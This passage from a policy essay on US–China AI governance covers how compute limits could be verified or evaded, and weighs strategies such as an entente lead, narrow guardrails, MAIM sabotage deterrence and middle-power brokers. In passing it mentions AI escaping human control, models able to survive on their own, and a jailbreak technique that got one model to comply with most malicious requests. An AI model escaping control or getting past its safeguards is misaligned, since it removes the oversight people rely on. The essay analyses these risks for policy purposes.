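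This is about 40 times the size at which satellites reliably find data centres. The site would need heavy power lines or its own power station, extensive cooling equipment, and hundreds of thousands of chips from an industry with very few suppliers. Builders, electricians and engineers would know something about it.

The government could make the site smaller by training for longer. But to stay below 10 megawatts with the same chips, it would have to train for 11 years, and the model would be long out of date by then. It could also divide the work among about 40 small sites. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, according to Ansari, but frontier models are much larger. The supply of chips might not be an obstacle, since the government would need 290,000 and about a million may be unaccounted for worldwide.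 However, it would have to gather its chips without anyone noticing.

A disguised site is also harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a government is actively hiding its data centres, nobody can rule out secret ones with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They think even 100,000 chips would be hard to conceal, and this example needs almost three times as many.

But the government may not need a secret site, because it would be easier to use a declared data centre and lie about what it was doing. Companies already run data centres of this size for ordinary business, so finding one does not prove a violation. Satellite images would not reveal the lie, and inspectors would have to rely on the methods that still need research.

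### Later training and everyday use

Training after the first large run, such as reinforcement learning, may use far less compute. One proposed treaty would ban further training above 10²³ operations. Twenty-nine of the chips in the example could exceed that limit in 100 days while using only about 40 kilowatts, too little for satellites to pick them out.

Larger reinforcement learning runs could escape detection for a different reason, which is that they resemble ordinary use. The model spends much of the time producing answers for a grader to score, which is close to what it does for customers. An inspector who saw busy chips and steady power use could not easily tell whether a company was serving its users or improving its next model. The work also divides easily among several sites.

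Everyday use of a model is even harder to observe. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government that promised to delete a dangerous model could not prove that it had kept no copy, even if it was telling the truth. Barnett therefore thinks that restraint has to begin before anyone trains such a model. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt frontier development, but deletion is hard to prove whether or not one shares that aim.

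Better methods will also shrink the first training run. Barnett cites estimates suggesting that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, the 400-megawatt site in the example would need 135 megawatts after one year and five after four. At the fastest, it would need seven after one year. The parties to an agreement would have to keep lowering its limit, and within a few years the limit could apply to sites too small to find.

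Governments could slow this by restricting research into more efficient training, but such a restriction is harder to check than a ban on large machines. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors could review the code of training runs on monitored chips and look for forbidden methods. They might also check the training data, although the techniques are not ready.

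### How much would an inspector have to see?

Reading a laboratory's training code would reveal the secrets its rivals want most. An inspector who only counts chips would learn much less, though the location and power supply of a country's largest data centres would help anyone planning to sabotage them. The trade-off between transparency and security is therefore worse for an agreement on what people do with compute than for one on how much they have.

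The INF sensor suggests a way to reduce the problem. A sealed device could examine a training run inside the data centre and report only whether it stayed within the limit. But each side would have to trust the device. Beijing already suspects American chips of containing hidden controls, and Washington would be unlikely to rely on reports from chips made by Huawei. Baker and colleagues see more promise in separate devices attached to the chips. Experts from both countries could take these devices apart and examine them before anyone installed them. Ansari thinks it would be enough for inspectors to be able to detect tampering, since a tamper-proof device may be impossible to make.

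Military data centres would remain a problem. Neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors into them, and if an agreement left them out, they would be the obvious place to cheat. The two sides could at least limit how many chips went to such sites if they could count new chips as they left the factory.

The United States has more to gain from inspections than China does, because outsiders can already learn a lot about American data centres from building permits, company reports and the press. American negotiators complained of a similar imbalance with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. They pressed for inspections that the Soviets resisted, since the Soviets could learn much of what they wanted from open sources.

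A third party could inspect both sides and tell each only whether the other was complying. But the United States reportedly infiltrated the UN inspections in Iraq, which gives Beijing a reason to doubt that such a body would keep China's secrets. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that technologically capable middle powers can act as go-betweens when the great powers cannot verify each other's claims, and studies South Korea, Singapore and India. All three have joined the American-led Pax Silica, so China might not accept them as neutral.

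## Should a leading state seek a deal, a larger lead or a deterrent?

Governments have to deal with their rivals long before inspectors could enforce a limit on AI training. The main strategies on offer each depend on what the rival believes:

| Strategy | What the rival has to believe | What may happen if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Build a large lead, then negotiate | It can't catch up, and the leader's terms are safe to accept | It races harder |
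| Agree on a few guardrails | The worst dangers are real, and the talks are not a trick | The talks achieve little, and some secrets may leak |
| Settle the rivalry over AI | The other side has stopped seeking dominance | Whoever trusted first falls behind |
| Threaten sabotage | The other side would detect a bid for dominance and attack it | It makes the bid, and the other side must attack or back down |
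| Let third countries vouch for both sides | The go-between is competent and neutral | It ignores the go-between's findings |

### A lead first, talks later

In October 2024 Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente strategy" for democracies. They would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Eventually even its worst adversaries would be better off giving up the competition than fighting "a superior foe". *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, had made a similar argument earlier that year. It compares the military advantage from superintelligence to that from nuclear weapons.

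Amodei has since added conditions. In January 2026, according to The Decoder, he wrote that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. In June, he proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that coalition members share chips freely, coordinate their safety rules, defend each other and reject AI-powered repression. Countries that were not natural allies could join if they met these standards, and ideally the whole world would join.

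Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could put American models 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. It cites estimates that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

Anthropic's case is partly about safety. In a close race, companies feel pressure to skip tests and governments hesitate to regulate. Chinese developers also seem less careful, since only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. When tested with a common technique for bypassing safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but thinks they will go best when the United States is far ahead.

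The Cold War gives that last claim mixed support. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan when only the United States had atomic bombs, and the first limits on long-range missiles came in 1972, after the Soviets had roughly caught up. But in 1979 NATO decided to put new missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate. Soviet negotiators walked out when the missiles arrived in 1983, but Moscow signed the INF Treaty four years later. Pressure helped in that case, though NATO was responding to Soviet missiles already in place, not building a commanding lead.

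China would also have to believe that it could safely accept the coalition's terms. In his 2024 essay, Amodei imagines giving everyone an AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped to topple the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević, and making it impossible for dictators to block. A Chinese leader who read this would conclude that accepting the deal would lead to his own removal. The June version is more reassuring because it promises each member full authority over its own affairs, but it still excludes governments that use AI for repression.

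In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2024) calls the entente strategy a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either one finishes. He thinks developers will learn how to build AGI before they learn how to control it, and that an American push to scale quickly virtually guarantees a Chinese one. Supporters of the entente agree that AI could escape human control, but they expect to avoid that outcome.

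A reader who replied to Tegmark argued that the decision to race depends partly on whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Suppose racing cuts the chance of permanent authoritarian rule from 30% to 10% but raises the chance of losing control from 5% to 15%. A country should then race if the two outcomes are equally bad, but not if losing control is more than twice as bad. Nobody has real figures, and people who start with different guesses can disagree for years without either side making a logical error.

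An 18-month lead over China would give the United States plenty of time to be careful, as Anthropic could argue, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still be racing each other unless their government made them all slow down. Amodei seems to accept this. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Amodei's June essay also calls for outside testing of powerful models and for government power to block dangerous ones. Without some rule of this kind, much of the safety benefit of a national lead would disappear.

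The coalition also has internal problems. Current Affairs calls Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies shockingly simplistic. His allies may worry more about losing access to American AI. On June 12, the day after he published his essay, the US Commerce Department ordered foreign users cut off from Fable 5 and a second model, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). A government that had joined the coalition for the benefits of American AI could have lost them overnight. The United States depends on its allies as well. Carnegie Endowment (2026) analysts argue that no democracy, including the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone.

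### A few guardrails between rivals

In May 2026, Scott Singer proposed talks between the two governments that would leave the competition in place and cover only extreme risks, starting with testing. Officials could compare ways of organising "red teams", which try to make a model misbehave. They could not explain the prompts they use to extract sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. Singer wants AI developers to help officials decide what they can safely say, but he also wants officials to remember that developers have their own interests.

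Others would turn a similarly short list into an international rule. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes a proposal from a group of strategic forecasters. The rule would cover only four extreme risks, so that it could not grow into sweeping global regulation.

In September 2026 Amodei told the UN Security Council that AI was the top issue in global security (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). He proposed starting with small agreements that any country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would next build ways to verify each other's commitments, then a global system of alerts, Roytburg reported. Amodei is the best-known advocate of a democratic lead, but he was asking for help from a Council that includes China and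 Russia, the coalition's likely adversaries.

His first stage would include no checks on compliance, a gap the Soviet Union exploited in the Biological Weapons Convention. A state could make its public models refuse to help with pathogens while keeping a secret model for its own laboratories. But even a ban that only made public models refuse would hinder terrorists, who worry both governments.

The order of Amodei's stages is debatable. An alert system is easier to set up than verification, and two days after his speech Washington and Beijing agreed to an incident channel without any means of verification. Governments might do better to start with whatever they can agree on.

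The main weakness of guardrails is that they do not slow the race. If Tegmark is right that racing is itself the danger, a ban on AI bioweapons removes one hazard and leaves the larger one. Singer would presumably reply that nothing more ambitious is available. Guardrails would also do the least harm of the strategies if they proved to be a mistake. If China is insincere, American officials will have wasted some meetings and perhaps revealed a testing method. The more likely harm is complacency, since leaders may mistake a pleasant summit for progress, as they arguably did in Shenzhen.

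Smaller developers complain instead that a few companies could end up controlling AI. Roytburg points out that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet demands for extensive testing and verification. Clement Delangue of Hugging Face told the Council that control of AI by a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI.

### A broader settlement

Some people want to change the relationship between the two countries. *Beyond Rivalry*, by the technology executive Alvin Graylin, argues for cooperation instead of a race. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing hopes the two countries can learn to see each other as "co-risk bearers". He suggests that they persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt their promise on nuclear weapons, and later extend it to other strategic weapons. They could also cooperate on forecasting disasters and detecting epidemics early.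 Sun denies that this would create a "G2", in which two powers run the world's affairs.

His colleague Xiao Qian says that Washington needs "a shift in mindset" and should stop treating China only as a rival. The essays by Xiao and colleagues are more specific about what Washington should change than about what Beijing would give up. Neither Xiao nor Sun offers a limit on Chinese developers.

*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes a more practical plan. A neutral body would write safety standards covering hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, and authorised auditors would certify models that met them. The United States could require cloud companies and websites such as Hugging Face to host foreign open-weight models only if they were certified. China could set up a similar system or rely on the American one.

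Both countries would gain something from certification, since MacCarthy expects them to ban each other's models without it. A ban would affect American companies, because Chinese open-weight models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. But certification covers only models that companies release, so a laboratory could still train a much stronger one and keep it in-house.

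Tegmark's own alternative requires less trust. Each country would set safety standards for its own AI companies, as countries do for drugs and aircraft. Companies could sell "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that do particular jobs, but AGI would have to wait until its developers could show with numbers that it was safe. Once the United States and China had adopted such rules to protect themselves, they would have a reason to impose them on everyone else.

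This works only if each government believes its rival is worried about its own safety. China's current rules mostly cover what public-facing AI services may say, so they are weak evidence of such a worry. The boundary of tool AI is also blurry, because the same general model can write a company's software and look for flaws in a power grid.

Singer rejects any grand bargain and is probably right about the near future, given that new chip controls arrived in the same week as a summit. A government that trusted its rival too early could lose a lead of several months before it discovered its mistake.

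### The threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and the expectation of sabotage would deter each state from trying. The rivals could start with spying, move on to covert cyberattacks that disrupted the AI's training, and bomb the data centres as a last resort.

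Hendrycks and his co-authors think the major powers are already close to this situation and should make it more stable. Governments could say in advance what they would attack, and build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Unlike the other strategies, MAIM does not require the rivals to trust each other or share any values.

Deterrence requires each state to know what the other is doing. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a bid for dominance may look like any other large training run. Suppose that one run in 20 is such a bid, and that a country's spies flag 90% of the bids and 10% of the ordinary runs. About two in three alarms would then be false. A government that bombed or hacked the target of every alarm would mostly hit ordinary businesses, but one that waited for certainty might act too late to stop a real bid.

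Critics such as Peter Wildeford have questioned whether rivals could see enough of each other's work, agree on where the red line was, or stop a project for long. Developers can copy a model, spread training over several sites and start again. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010 but delayed Iran's nuclear work by perhaps only a year. Iraq and Iran were much weaker than the United States or China. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, and decided against it.

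Hendrycks has replied that deterrence can work without perfect knowledge. A government planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project might well hesitate if it thought there was a one-in-three chance of losing it. But fear of sabotage might also make it hide the project, bury the data centres or hurry to finish. The worst case is that the rival doesn't believe the threat, because the threatening government must then either start a conflict with a nuclear power or reveal that it was bluffing.

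The threat is more believable as a way to enforce an agreement. Barnett thinks leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to act against a violator. An agreed limit would also supply the red line that MAIM lacks.

### Go-betweens

Ha-Chi Tran's *Brokerage in the Black Box* argues that because even developers can't fully explain what their AI models do, people have to rely on audits and certificates, which gives influence to whoever issues credible ones. Tran thinks "technological swing states", which have real expertise and ties to both powers, can issue them.

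The three states in the study use different methods. South Korea delays and hedges. It makes over 60% of the world's memory chips and sent more than half its chip exports to China in 2024, but relies on the United States for its defence. After the American export controls of 2022, it won waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying American equipment to their factories in China. Singapore works with each power on particular tasks, and companies use its AI governance framework, first issued in 2019, as a template. India tries to change what the debate is about, and used the 2023 G20 summit to shift attention from security towards development.

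These cases show that middle powers can gain freedom of action for themselves. They are weaker evidence that middle powers can act as brokers, because neither Washington nor Beijing accepted a middle power's assurance about the other in any of them. A precedent from 1986 is discouraging. Six countries, including India, Mexico and Sweden, offered to help monitor a halt to nuclear tests, and Moscow was receptive but Washington declined.

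The position is also fragile. Tran notes that by mid-2025 American officials were signalling that they might withdraw South Korea's waivers. In November 2026 the new chip rule put Singapore on a list of places from which chips might leak to China. A country that depends on one power's permission will have trouble looking neutral to the other. Go-betweens may do better with modest work, such as running a shared set of harmless test questions or translating each side's incident categories for the other.

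### How long will these choices last?

A government might reasonably prefer to wait and see how dangerous AI becomes. In the South China Morning Post's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, warns that delay makes the dangers harder to contain. *The Closing Window* works out why. Barnett lists 15 developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to undo:

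| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient training methods, new kinds of AI, and the creation or release of catastrophically dangerous models, including ones that can survive on their own |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing or new chips, training spread over many sites, failed limits on research, public dependence on AI, and geopolitical change |
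| Reversible | Ways to cheat chip monitors, company lobbying, refusal of inspections, and unwillingness to enforce a deal |

Most of the political obstacles are reversible; a president could quickly drop an objection to inspectors, for example. The most permanent changes are technical, such as the discovery of a cheaper way to train a model. Waiting for better relations therefore has a downside even if relations do improve, because technical changes made in the meantime are hard to undo. Barnett adds that there will be no clear signal when a point of no return is near, and that states expecting a ban may stockpile chips beforehand.

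He says governments should track chips, rent out computing power rather than sell chips to many small buyers, and keep advanced chipmaking in few hands. The United States and China could also tell each other where their large data centres are. He doesn't ask governments to stop development now, and most of these steps would also be useful under a much milder policy than a halt.

His plan for an eventual halt draws on *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes introducing restrictions in stages and admits that they would hurt industry and financial markets. Barnett thinks such a regime could start with a deal between the United States and China, who would then each bring in their allies.

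This is plausible for hardware, because most frontier developers and chip suppliers are in the United States, China or places friendly to the United States. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1968 with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most of the world eventually joined.

The allies might not all follow, though, because many countries already work with both sides. France and China stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. The world has lived with those exceptions because each country had to build its own weapons, but a single holdout that published a dangerous AI model would make it available to everyone.

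A US–China agreement looks necessary for a lasting limit. It would probably be enough at first, while frontier training needs huge sites and rare chips, but it would become less adequate every year as training gets cheaper. Barnett names looser alliances and the spread of AI to more countries as threats to his own plan.

### Which strategies go together?

A lead and a few guardrails can coexist, at least for a while. Amodei supports both, and the American government has in effect been pursuing both, tightening chip controls while it talks to China about incidents. This works best for dangers that neither side wants to use as leverage, and less well for limits on development, which the country behind is likely to distrust.

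"Chips for Peace", a framework published by LawAI, proposes using a lead in AI to secure a deal. The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely and use their control of the chip supply to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. Regulating themselves first is sensible, because a leader is more credible if it accepts restraints before asking others to do so. It would be more credible still if it said in advance how much of its lead it would give up for safety. Without that commitment, it will always have a reason to extend its lead a little further.

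Pursuing a large lead conflicts with deterrence by sabotage. An American plan to get two years ahead and then dictate terms would look to Beijing very much like the bid for dominance that MAIM is supposed to punish. Pursuing the lead therefore invites an attack unless the threat of sabotage is empty, in which case MAIM has failed. *Superintelligence Strategy* tries to avoid this conflict by recommending that the United States compete in chips and drones without racing alone to superintelligence, but this works only if a rival can tell the two apart.

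The threat of sabotage also makes inspections harder to accept, because a list of a country's data centres doubles as a list of targets.

Barnett wants chipmaking to stay concentrated so that governments can count new chips, and export controls help with that for now. But if the controls drive China to build a separate supply chain, the United States will lose some of its lead and some of its ability to verify a deal.

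Mediators can help with guardrails or a settlement, but a strict coalition leaves them little room to do so. Amodei wants to make staying outside the coalition less and less attractive, and Singapore would be of no use as a broker if it had to choose a side.

Some steps make sense whichever strategy a government prefers. A working channel for communicating about incidents, better protection for model weights and reliable records of where chips go would help a country that wanted a deal, and would reduce its lead only slightly if no deal were reached.
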